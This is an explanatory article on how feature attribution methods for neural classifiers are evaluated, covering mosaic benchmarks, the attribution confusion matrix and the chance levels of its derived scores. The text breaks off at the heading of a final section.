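# Evaluating feature attribution methods with a confusion matrix, and the biases this reveals

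## What feature attributions are and why they are hard to check

A feature attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to that output. The features are pixels or patches of pixels in an image, and words in a text. Developers use these numbers to find out what a neural network relies on, because the network itself returns only a prediction. The many existing methods often give quite different numbers for the same prediction.

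*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog in which an image classifier can find evidence for both "tiger cat" and "boxer". Suppose a user wants to know where the "tiger cat" score comes from, runs an attribution method for that class and colours the photograph by the result. The colour should fall on the cat. If it falls on the dog, the answer is wrong, or at least needs explaining. A less visible failure occurs when the colour traces both animals and stays where it is after the user switches from "tiger cat" to "boxer". *Grad-CAM* reports this failure for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient-based technique whose pictures for the two classes were nearly identical. The paper's own method, also called Grad-CAM, marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

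The attribution map is the full set of numbers for one input, and the target class is the class whose score the user wants to explain. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an attribution method as a function of the model, the input and the output class. A positive value is usually read as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it, as *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu, in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

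Not every method's signs can be read that way. A negative gradient at a pixel only means that brightening the pixel would lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients even though the ball is what the classifier should detect.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a system that colours random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the colours have nothing to do with how the model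 reached its output. A map can also be faithful but unconvincing. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckled maps they set out to clean up might be accurate, because the network could be using scattered pixels.

### How the methods compute their numbers

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the target class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Raw gradients look noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues showed that they can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. They saw little change beyond about 50 copies.

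Gradients have a second weakness. Take a model with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone produced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this case to motivate Integrated Gradients. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, accumulates the gradients on the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

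$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to the difference in output between input and baseline, F(x) − F(x′). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. However, *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that with a zero baseline, features at or near zero never appear on the map, so a black ball would be missing no matter how much the classifier relied on it.

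Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps each show where a visual pattern occurs in the image. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse (14 × 14 cells for some common networks) and contains no negative attribution.

The averaging gives little weight to patterns that cover a small area. In a toy example from *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), three patterns fill 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells and receive weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small ones appear faint. Grad-CAM++ weights the positive gradients at each location separately, which gives the three patterns equal weight. It is meant to cover whole objects, and several objects of the same class.

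Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the input pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text classifiers, where the score is divided among words instead. Bach and colleagues define LRP by the constraint that the total is conserved, not by one formula, so different versions can produce different maps.

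LIME treats the model as a black box. It cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original image. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions for the patches.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's attribution is the average change in the output when that feature is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the features on one at a time. The attributions plus a base value equal the output. With n features there are n! orders, so practical versions approximate this average. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the general-purpose version, Kernel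 SHAP, as a combination of LIME's linear model with Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that Lundberg and Lee's axioms single out the Shapley value only after someone has decided what the output is when some features are missing, and that this decision affects the attributions.

Unlike all of these methods, B-cos networks change the model itself. Each unit's response shrinks when its input points in a different direction from its weights. The name refers to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to a power B. For any one input, the whole network is equivalent to a single linear transformation. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient gives contributions that add up to the class score.

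### Why no answer key exists

Requiring attributions to sum to the change in a model's output doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the model outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change to the first number, because the first is always the smaller along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each, because the output rises only after both numbers have changed from the baseline, and either can be the last to change. Both answers sum to 1 and follow from reasonable principles, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective. Since even this simple function has no single agreed attribution, researchers can't look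 up the correct one for a deep network with 50,000 input pixels.

Common sense is an unreliable check on an attribution map, because a classifier may rely on the background rather than the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, and the LIME explanation highlighted the snow. The explanation was faithful to a bad model, so it would be a mistake to blame LIME for not highlighting the animal. A map that highlighted the husky's face would have been misleading.

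Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 named snow or background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the cue. The sample is small, and the experimenters knew what the classifier relied on because they had planted the cue, whereas people using a classifier ordinarily don't know this.

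Without such knowledge, researchers use substitutes. The most common is deletion, which masks the features with the highest attribution and measures how far the model's score falls. But an image full of masked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Selvaraju and colleagues used a related check, comparing attribution maps with the changes in score caused by covering one patch at a time. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both correlations are weak, and the comparison doesn't show whether the attribution maps or the covering test is at fault.

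Another substitute is human annotation. People draw a box around the object, and the score is the share of attribution inside it. This assumes that the model uses only the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also receives attribution, quite possibly because it helps the network recognise the butterfly. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more basic objection, that human labels reflect what the model ought to do, so a test built on them tends to measure plausibility. The same objection applies to judging maps by eye, which is how Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with other methods.

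A third approach replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is correct, though, because a map can change and still be wrong.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of separated errors due to the altered input from those due to a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

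### From classifier errors to attribution errors

Classifiers themselves are much easier to grade. Give one 100 photographs, 50 with a cat and 50 without, and count the outcomes in a confusion matrix:

| | Output "cat" | Output "no cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the photograph | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No cat in the photograph | 5 false positives | 45 true negatives |

Of the 45 photographs that the classifier labelled "cat", 40 contain one, a precision of about 0.89. It found 40 of the 50 cats, a recall of 0.80, and correctly rejected 45 of the 50 photographs without a cat, a specificity of 0.90. These measures depend on the row labels, which someone assigned before the classifier ran. In an attribution map, the sign of each value can serve as the column label, but there are no row labels, because nobody can say whether a patch of snow is evidence for "wolf" without knowing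 how the model works.

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) supplies the missing rows by controlling the input. It joins photographs of different classes into one test image, called a mosaic, so that each photograph's class label also labels a region of the mosaic. If the target class is "cat", the cat photographs form the target region, and positive attribution on a dog photograph counts as an error. This method assumes only that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class than in others, which is a weaker assumption than the one behind a box around the object. The evidence can be anywhere in the photograph, so attribution on the sofa under the cat counts as correct.

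Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies less strongly here, but it still applies in part because the labels come from people. For example, suppose Ribeiro's classifier is given a photograph of a wolf in snow beside one of a husky in snow, with "wolf" as the target class. A faithful map would place positive attribution on the snow in both photographs. The attribution on the husky photograph would count as an error in the map, even though the classifier made the mistake.

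## Building the matrix from inputs with known regions

In most earlier tests, people marked the object itself, which locates it more precisely than the photograph labels used for a mosaic. The best known is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues used in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to compare maps of what a classifier attends to. For every class of object in a photograph, the tester computes a map and finds its highest point. The map scores a hit if this point lies on an annotated object of that class, and a miss otherwise. The annotations were boxes in one dataset and outlines in another. *There and Back Again* (2020) also accepts points up to 15 pixels away from the object, and averages accuracy across classes so that a common class doesn't count for more than a rare one.

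The pointing game uses one point of the map and ignores the rest, including all negative attribution. It also works only if the annotators marked what the classifier uses. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of a couple with a child, in which the map for "father" lies mostly on the child. They take this as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with the presence of children. An annotator would have marked the man, so a map that is informative about the classifier would count as a miss. For the same reason, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, consider the pointing game better suited to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

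Before the image mosaic existed, researchers working on text had found a way to avoid relying on annotators. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) played the pointing game on hybrid documents, which combine text from documents with different labels. The highest-scoring word should then come from a document with the right label. They also ran the game on manually annotated newsgroup posts. On newsgroup text, a method that scored words by the size of the gradient hit the right region in 79% of hybrid documents and 74% of annotated ones when applied to a convolutional network. With an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, the figures were 25% and 7%. A random guess may not succeed equally often in both versions, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the annotations, but the choice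 of ground truth clearly affects how good a method looks.

### The image mosaic

Arias-Duart and colleagues build a mosaic by choosing a target class, drawing two photographs of that class and two from the other classes at random, and placing the four in random order in a two-by-two grid. The attribution method then explains the score of the target class for the whole grid. They made 100 mosaics per class for their smaller datasets and ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

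Each photograph measures 224 × 224 pixels, the size the networks were trained on, so the mosaic measures 448 × 448. Shrinking the mosaic to 224 × 224 would halve the width of details such as eyes and wheels, and the network might no longer recognise them. Two of the three networks in the study, AlexNet and VGG16, originally accepted only 224 × 224 images. Current versions can process the larger image because they contain a pooling layer that reduces feature maps of any size to a fixed size.

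The photographs in each mosaic are placed in random order because position affects the result. Arias-Duart and colleagues tried all six ways of placing two cats among two dogs, with 2,812 mosaics for each, and measured Focus, the share of Grad-CAM's positive attribution that landed on the cats. Focus tended to be higher when the cats were next to each other, especially in the top row. Part of the reason may be that attribution spills over the edge of a photograph, and two cats placed diagonally share twice as much border with the dogs as two cats in a row. Spilling doesn't explain why the top row did better than the bottom row, though. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose random placement because they couldn't assume that the pattern would hold for other classes, datasets and models.

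They regard the mosaic as an improvement on deletion tests because it leaves the pixels of each photograph untouched, and only the borders look unlike the training data. The mosaic as a whole is still an unusual image, however. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars and recorded the predictions of ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Its first choice was "tabby" for 27% of the mosaics, "sports car" for 17.5%, and another class for the rest. Some of these other answers may have been near misses, since ImageNet has several other labels for cats and cars. The top five choices included "tabby" for 73% of the mosaics and "sports car" for 76.5%. Still, a tester who asks why the network predicted "tabby" is often asking about a class that wasn't its first choice.

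Studies also differ in which photographs they allow. Arias-Duart and colleagues exclude all training images. Fresz and colleagues used training images for two of their three datasets, and found no relevant difference when they tried unseen ones. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) also uses two-by-two grids, but includes only photographs that the model classifies correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99. This makes it more likely that the model has found evidence for the class in the photograph, so a badly placed attribution is more likely to be the method's fault. However, it also leaves out inputs on which the model does badly, and people often want explanations for those.

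### The text mosaic

Mariotti and colleagues adapted the mosaic to text classification. A text mosaic is a string of N sentences in random order, half of them from the target class. A special marker opens the string and another follows each sentence, because the language models being tested require this format. The markers receive attribution like any other token (a word or part of a word), but Mariotti and colleagues exclude it from the calculation. They used four sentences per mosaic for short film reviews and for tweets sorted by emotion. For longer film reviews they used two, each under 256 tokens, because the model, DistilBERT, accepts at most 512 tokens.

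Photographs in a mosaic all have the same number of pixels, but sentences differ in length, and a long sentence can receive more attribution simply because it has more words. Mariotti and colleagues therefore divide each sentence's attribution by its length. Suppose the total positive attribution is 10 for a target sentence of 5 words and 20 for a sentence of 20 words from another class. Without the division, two thirds of the positive attribution would fall on the sentence from the other class. After the division, the values are 2 and 1, so two thirds falls on the target sentence.

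Dividing by sentence length reduces the contribution of a single decisive word in longer sentences. A word with an attribution of 10 contributes 2 in a sentence of 5 words but only 0.5 in a sentence of 20. If a model bases its prediction on one word of a long review, a method that finds this word scores low compared with a method that spreads attribution over the whole review.

Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that the model classified correctly, for much the same reason as Rao and colleagues. To check the effect of this rule on the tweets, they also built mosaics from misclassified sentences. The scores were lower and varied more but were still high, so the methods evidently found some evidence for the labelled class even in sentences that the model had assigned to another class.

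A language model can also process a sentence differently depending on the text around it. To test for this, Mariotti and colleagues repeated a single sentence several times in one mosaic, ranked its words by attribution in each copy and compared the rankings. Across 1,000 sentences, the agreement was about 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, and it stayed high for longer mosaics and other separators. They also swapped the order of sentences from different classes and saw no significant change. Both checks show that position matters little. But they don't compare a sentence in a mosaic with the same sentence on its own, so a neighbour from another class could still affect the attributions regardless of order.

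### Filling the four cells

Focus uses only positive attribution. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggested in the same paper that negative attribution might supply a counterpart to recall, and left this for later work. The full matrix followed in 2023, when Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, introduced the attribution confusion matrix. It crosses the sign of the attribution with the region in which it lies:

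| | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Target region | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Rest of the mosaic | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

In a classifier's confusion matrix every photograph counts once. Here the entries are attribution mass, the sum of the absolute attribution values, so a pixel with an attribution of 2 counts twice as much as a pixel with an attribution of 1. Take a mosaic of two cat photographs and two dog photographs, with "cat" as the target class, and suppose that a method distributes its attribution as follows:

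| Photograph | Sum of positive values | Sum of negative values |
|---|---|---|
| First cat | +30 | −5 |
| Second cat | +18 | −7 |
| First dog | +8 | −16 |
| Second dog | +4 | −12 |

The positive mass on the cats is 30 + 18 = 48, the true-positive cell, and the negative mass on the cats is 5 + 7 = 12, the false-negative cell. The positive mass on the dogs is 8 + 4 = 12, the false-positive cell, and the negative mass on the dogs is 16 + 12 = 28, the true-negative cell. The total is 100, so each cell is also a percentage of all the attribution in the mosaic.

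The tester has to sort the values by sign before adding them up. If each photograph's values were summed first, the cats would have +25 and +11 and the dogs −8 and −8. The matrix would then show 36 true positives, 16 true negatives and no errors, although almost a quarter of the attribution had the wrong sign for its region. Some cancelling can also happen inside the attribution method. Fresz and colleagues ran SHAP on square patches 56 pixels wide, 64 to a mosaic, and each patch received a single number, so evidence for and against the class within a patch can cancel out. Integrated Gradients gives every pixel its own number, so the same conflicting evidence could appear in two cells of the matrix. A coarse method may therefore show fewer errors than a fine one without being more faithful.

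Multiplying a whole map by a constant scales all four cells by the same factor, so dividing each map by its largest absolute value, as Fresz and colleagues do, leaves their scores the same. Adding a constant can change the cells' proportions. Display software often shifts the values so that the lowest becomes zero, which in the example would empty both negative cells and turn the evidence against "cat" into weak evidence for it. Arias-Duart and colleagues skip any processing that a method applies only for display.

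The name "false negative" can mislead readers who know it from classification. A classifier that overlooks a cat produces a false negative, but an attribution method that gives the cat's whole photograph zero attribution adds nothing to any cell of the matrix. In the example, moving all 48 units of positive attribution to the first cat would leave the matrix unchanged. The false-negative cell contains evidence for the target class that the method has given the wrong sign, but not evidence it has missed altogether. Fresz and colleagues describe the extreme case of a method that marks only one pixel. If that pixel lies in the target region, the score is perfect, even though the map would be useless.

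### The sign of the negative cells

The papers that restate the definition print it in a form that doesn't work, because read literally it makes FN and TN negative. Mariotti and colleagues define these two cells as sums of min(0, a), where a is a token's attribution. Fresz and colleagues likewise add up the attributions below zero. Both papers then put the results into the ordinary formulas for classifiers.

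Suppose a map has a positive mass of 8 in the target region and 2 elsewhere, and a negative mass of 3 in each. Accuracy is the correctly placed share of all attribution, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). With the cells as printed, it comes to

$$\frac{8 + (-3)}{8 + (-3) + 2 + (-3)} = \frac{5}{4} = 1.25$$

A share can't be larger than 1. With absolute values, the result is (8 + 3) / (8 + 3 + 2 + 3) = 11/16, or about 0.69. The printed version is also undefined when a map contains as much negative as positive attribution, because the denominator is then zero.

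The published results suggest that the problem is only in the notation. Fresz and colleagues state that their scores range between 0 and 1. Mariotti and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model with random parameters and obtained a bell curve centred on 0.51. Attributions like these tend to contain similar amounts of positive and negative mass, so the printed formula would have divided by numbers close to zero and produced widely scattered values. Both studies must have used absolute values, and anyone who programs the scores from the printed definitions should do the same. Focus isn't affected, because it uses only the two positive cells.

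Attribution values have to be sorted by sign before taking their absolute values. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations that includes Focus, has an option, off by default, that takes the absolute values first. In the example with the cats and dogs, Focus is 48 out of 60 units of positive attribution, or 0.80. With absolute values taken first, the cats would have 60 out of 100 units, and Focus would fall to 0.60. The method would lose points for its negative attribution on the dogs, which the confusion matrix counts as correct.

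### Methods without negative values

Two of the four cells stay empty if a method produces no negative values. In their image experiments, Fresz and colleagues obtained negative values only from B-cos networks, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP. For LIME, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad they could calculate Focus but none of the scores that need the negative cells.

Some methods produce no negative values because of how they work. Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues proposed together with the pointing game, passes a signal down through the network like a random walk. The value at each location is the probability that the walk arrives there, so it can't be negative. The same paper also contains a version that could have had negative values. The plain map for "elephant" also marked a zebra in the photograph, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted a second map, for "not elephant".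 The difference is negative wherever the evidence against an elephant is stronger. They set these negative values to zero, which suited their purpose of locating objects.

Several well-known methods lack signed attributions because of a similar choice. Grad-CAM discards its negative values in the last step. LIME's coefficients can have either sign, but Fresz and colleagues used LIME as a mask that either shows or hides each patch of the image, and Arias-Duart and colleagues kept only the five most relevant patches. Mariotti and colleagues, who worked with text, used the coefficients as attributions, so all four cells of the matrix could be filled for LIME. LIME can also express evidence against a class in an image, but neither image study kept the signs.

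Whether LRP produces negative values depends on the rule it uses. Suppose a neuron has a share of 6 and receives contributions of +3 and −1 from two inputs. The proportional rule divides the share by the total contribution, 2, and gives the inputs 9 and −3. A common alternative weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the first input gets the whole 6 and the second gets nothing. Arias-Duart and colleagues used these settings in the convolutional layers. This suited their study of positive attribution, but the same settings would remove much of the negative attribution that belongs in the matrix's negative cells. LRP results from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same rule.

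Gradients raise a further difficulty for text. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient has one value for each number, so the experimenter has to combine these values into one attribution per word. Mariotti and colleagues take the mean, which keeps the sign. Poerner and colleagues' gradient method, in the version described above, uses the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative. Even a signed gradient map can mislead, as with the dark ball on a bright background. It fills all four cells, but the numbers may not measure what those cells are meant to measure.

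### Should there be negative evidence outside the target region?

Focus needs only the assumption that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class. The full matrix also needs the assumption, stated by Mariotti and colleagues, that evidence against the target class should lie in the sentences from other classes. Fresz and colleagues similarly interpret negative attribution as a contribution to the prediction of other classes. This second assumption is much stronger than the first, because a dog photograph that contains no evidence for the cat class may also contain no evidence against it.

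If a method gives the two dogs exactly zero attribution and treats the cats as before, its matrix has 48 true positives, 12 false negatives, and no true negatives or false positives. The method made no mistake on the dogs, but this adds nothing to its true negatives. If it then put one unit of positive attribution on a dog, all its attribution outside the target region would be wrong, whereas 28 of the 40 units there were right in the original example. A score based only on the proportion of the dogs' attribution that is correct would rank the original method higher, even though that method put 12 times as much positive attribution on them.

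Rao and colleagues were concerned about grids containing two breeds of dog. The model classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the score for the first breed also responded to features of the second dog, so an attribution on the second dog could be faithful. Their DiFull test rules this out by passing the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and giving each one its own classification head, the final stage that turns features into class scores. Because the score from one head can't depend on the other three photographs, the only correct attribution for those three is zero. Two of the four photographs show the same class, so a method that merely highlights everything typical of that class will also mark the one that can't affect the score.

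*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the work, describes the regions of an ordinary grid as "good" and "bad" and those of DiFull as "possible" and "impossible". In an impossible region, negative attribution is just as wrong as positive attribution, but an attribution confusion matrix would count negative attribution there as a true negative. Rao and colleagues' own score measures only positive attribution, so it doesn't credit this error but can't detect it either.

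DiFull is artificial, because ordinary networks don't keep parts of an image apart. Rao and colleagues also propose an intermediate setting, DiPart, in which each photograph still has its own head but features near a border can depend on the neighbouring photograph. In their ordinary grid, the network scores each location for the class and averages the scores, so every photograph can influence the final score. Whether a dog photograph counts against "cat" in this grid depends on the network's learned parameters and, for some attribution methods, also on the baseline they compare it with.

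Suppose the "cat" score of a mosaic of two cat and two dog photographs is the average of four separate scores, 4 for each cat and 0 for each dog, so the mosaic scores 2. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, the attributions depend on how a black square scores. If it scores 1, replacing it with a dog lowers the average, and each dog photograph receives a total of (0 − 1)/4 = −0.25. If it scores −1, each dog photograph receives +0.25. The dogs therefore contribute net true-negative mass in the first case and net false-positive mass in the second. The network gives the mosaic the same score in both cases, and both maps correctly account for the difference from their baseline.

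The output that the method explains matters just as much. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a two-class classifier gives a mosaic logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If a dog photograph raises the "dog" logit to 2 and leaves the "cat" logit unchanged, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.5. The dog photograph is then strong evidence against "cat" if the method explains the probability, but no evidence if it explains the logit. Arias-Duart and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the logits, and Quantus also uses logits by default.

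The assumption has some support even when the method explains logits. Training a classifier on dogs pushes the "cat" logit down relative to the "dog" logit, so many networks will learn features that count against "cat". But adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the predictions don't determine whether a dog photograph's contribution to the "cat" logit is positive or negative.

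The assumption is therefore safest for a task with two opposed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, where praise is evidence against a negative verdict. It is weaker for ImageNet, where one of Fresz and colleagues' mosaics combines photographs of lorikeets, which are small parrots, with mashed potato and an American chameleon. A network might have learned that mashed potato is evidence against a parrot, but it could also recognise parrots by their feathers and beaks and detect neither in the potato. If the lorikeet logit works in the second way, a faithful method should produce a low true-negative mass.

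## The scores computed from the matrix and their chance levels

Arias-Duart and colleagues proposed the attribution confusion matrix so that testers could reuse the many scores that already exist for classifiers. The mosaic of two cats and two dogs gave 48 true positives, 12 false positives, 12 false negatives and 28 true negatives. Call the method that produced this map method A. Its scores are:

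| Score | Formula | Plain meaning | Method A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (Focus) | TP / (TP + FP) | share of the positive attribution that lies on the cats | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of the cats' attribution that is positive | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of the dogs' attribution that is negative | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | share of the dogs' attribution that is positive | 12/40 = 0.30 |
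| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of the cats' attribution that is negative | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | share of all attribution whose sign fits its region | 76/100 = 0.76 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 96/120 = 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | average of the correct shares in the two regions | 0.75 |
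| Matthews correlation coefficient | see below | correlation between sign and region | 0.50 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when the sign of the attribution has nothing to do with the region:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For method A this is (48 × 28 − 12 × 12) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40) = 1200/2400 = 0.50.

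The first seven scores are those Fresz and colleagues propose for images. The original Focus study used only precision, and the score that Mariotti and colleagues call TextFocus is accuracy. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient are standard for classifiers, but neither Fresz and colleagues nor the TextFocus study includes them.

Two of the seven scores are redundant, because the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity and the false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. The scores in each pair therefore gave the same result when Fresz and colleagues measured how consistently four attribution methods ranked across different mosaics. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all mosaics give the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. For ImageNet mosaics and the ResNet50 network, alpha was 0.85 for recall and the false-negative rate, and 0.49 for specificity and the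 false-positive rate.

The other scores overlap too, because they depend only on the proportions of the four cells, and three numbers are enough to fix those. For example, method A's precision of 0.80, recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.70 are enough to calculate those proportions and all the other scores. Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient are still useful as summaries, because each weighs the errors differently.

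### What a method scores by chance

A precision of 0.80 means little unless we know the precision of a method that ignores the regions. Powers (2020) makes this point about classifiers in *Evaluation*, warning that precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are all biased and that people shouldn't use them without knowing their chance levels.

Arias-Duart and colleagues give a chance level of 0.5 for precision. Two of the four photographs belong to the target class and cover half of the mosaic, so positive attribution placed without regard to the classes falls on them half of the time. Fresz and colleagues apply the same figure to all seven of their scores, but it is wrong for several of them.

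Recall shows the problem most clearly. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) defines the chance level of a classifier's recall as the share of cases that the classifier labels positive. For example, a classifier that labels every photograph "cat" finds all the cats. In an attribution matrix, the equivalent is the positive share, the fraction of all attribution mass that is positive. Neither the Focus study nor Fresz and colleagues work out what follows from this, but the calculation is short.

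Let the target region cover a share p of the input, and let s be the positive share. A method that ignores the regions puts a share p of its positive mass in the target region, and the same share of its negative mass. If the total mass is 1, the cells are

$$TP = ps, \quad FP = (1-p)s, \quad FN = p(1-s), \quad TN = (1-p)(1-s)$$

Recall is then ps / (ps + p(1 − s)) = s, and the other formulas simplify in the same way:

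| Score | Chance level | Chance level if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | p | 1/2 |
| Recall | s | s |
| Specificity | 1 − s | 1 − s |
| Accuracy | ps + (1 − p)(1 − s) | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2ps / (p + s) | 2s / (2s + 1) |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0 |

In a mosaic with two target photographs out of four, the chance level is 0.5 for precision, accuracy and balanced accuracy. It is also 0.5 for recall, specificity and F1, but only if the method produces as much negative as positive attribution. A recall of 0.98 would be excellent for such a method, but it is the chance level for a method whose attribution is 98% positive.

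Fresz and colleagues' reliability figures contain a likely example. In one dataset, they paired Bernese Mountain Dogs with Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs because they expected the networks to have trouble telling the breeds apart. If the network can't tell them apart, no method can do much better than another at placing attribution on the right dog. Accordingly, with ResNet50, agreement between mosaics on which method was best was low for precision (alpha 0.24) and accuracy (0.35), but it was almost perfect for recall (0.98) and specificity (0.96).

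Fresz and colleagues count it as a benefit that the other scores are more reliable than precision. A simpler explanation for this reliability is that recall and specificity mostly measured the positive share. B-cos, one of the four methods, produces almost no negative attribution, so it tends to have high recall and low specificity in every mosaic, wherever its attribution lies. This makes the rankings very consistent, but they don't help anyone choose the method that best locates the evidence.

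### Random networks and random numbers

Experiments support the calculated chance level for precision. Arias-Duart and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs, with "cat" as the target class. The mean Focus was 0.94 for a trained VGG16 network and 0.49 for the same architecture with random parameters. They also randomised three networks one layer at a time, starting from the output, and randomising the top layer alone brought the mean down to about 0.5. In the TextFocus study, the accuracy score was 0.51 with a random text model, which also agrees with the calculation.

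These figures are averages, and the scores of single mosaics vary around them. Mariotti and colleagues simulated this variation with 1,000 artificial mosaics of four sentences, drawing each token's attribution from a normal distribution centred on zero. The accuracies centred on 0.5 and varied less when the sentences were longer. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation is roughly 0.63 divided by the square root of the number of tokens in the mosaic, which is 0.07 for four sentences of 20 tokens and half that for four sentences of 80. A single mosaic of short sentences could therefore easily score 0.57 by chance, but a mean of 0.57 over 1,000 such mosaics would be very unlikely.

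A method can also deviate from chance on one class even if its attributions don't depend on the target class. Suppose cat photographs have more contrast than dog photographs, and a method puts 60% of its positive attribution on the cats whichever class is the target. Its precision is 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog". Testing only with "cat" as the target would make the method look better than chance, but its average over both classes is 0.50. A test should therefore use each class as the target equally often.

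### When the target region is not half of the input

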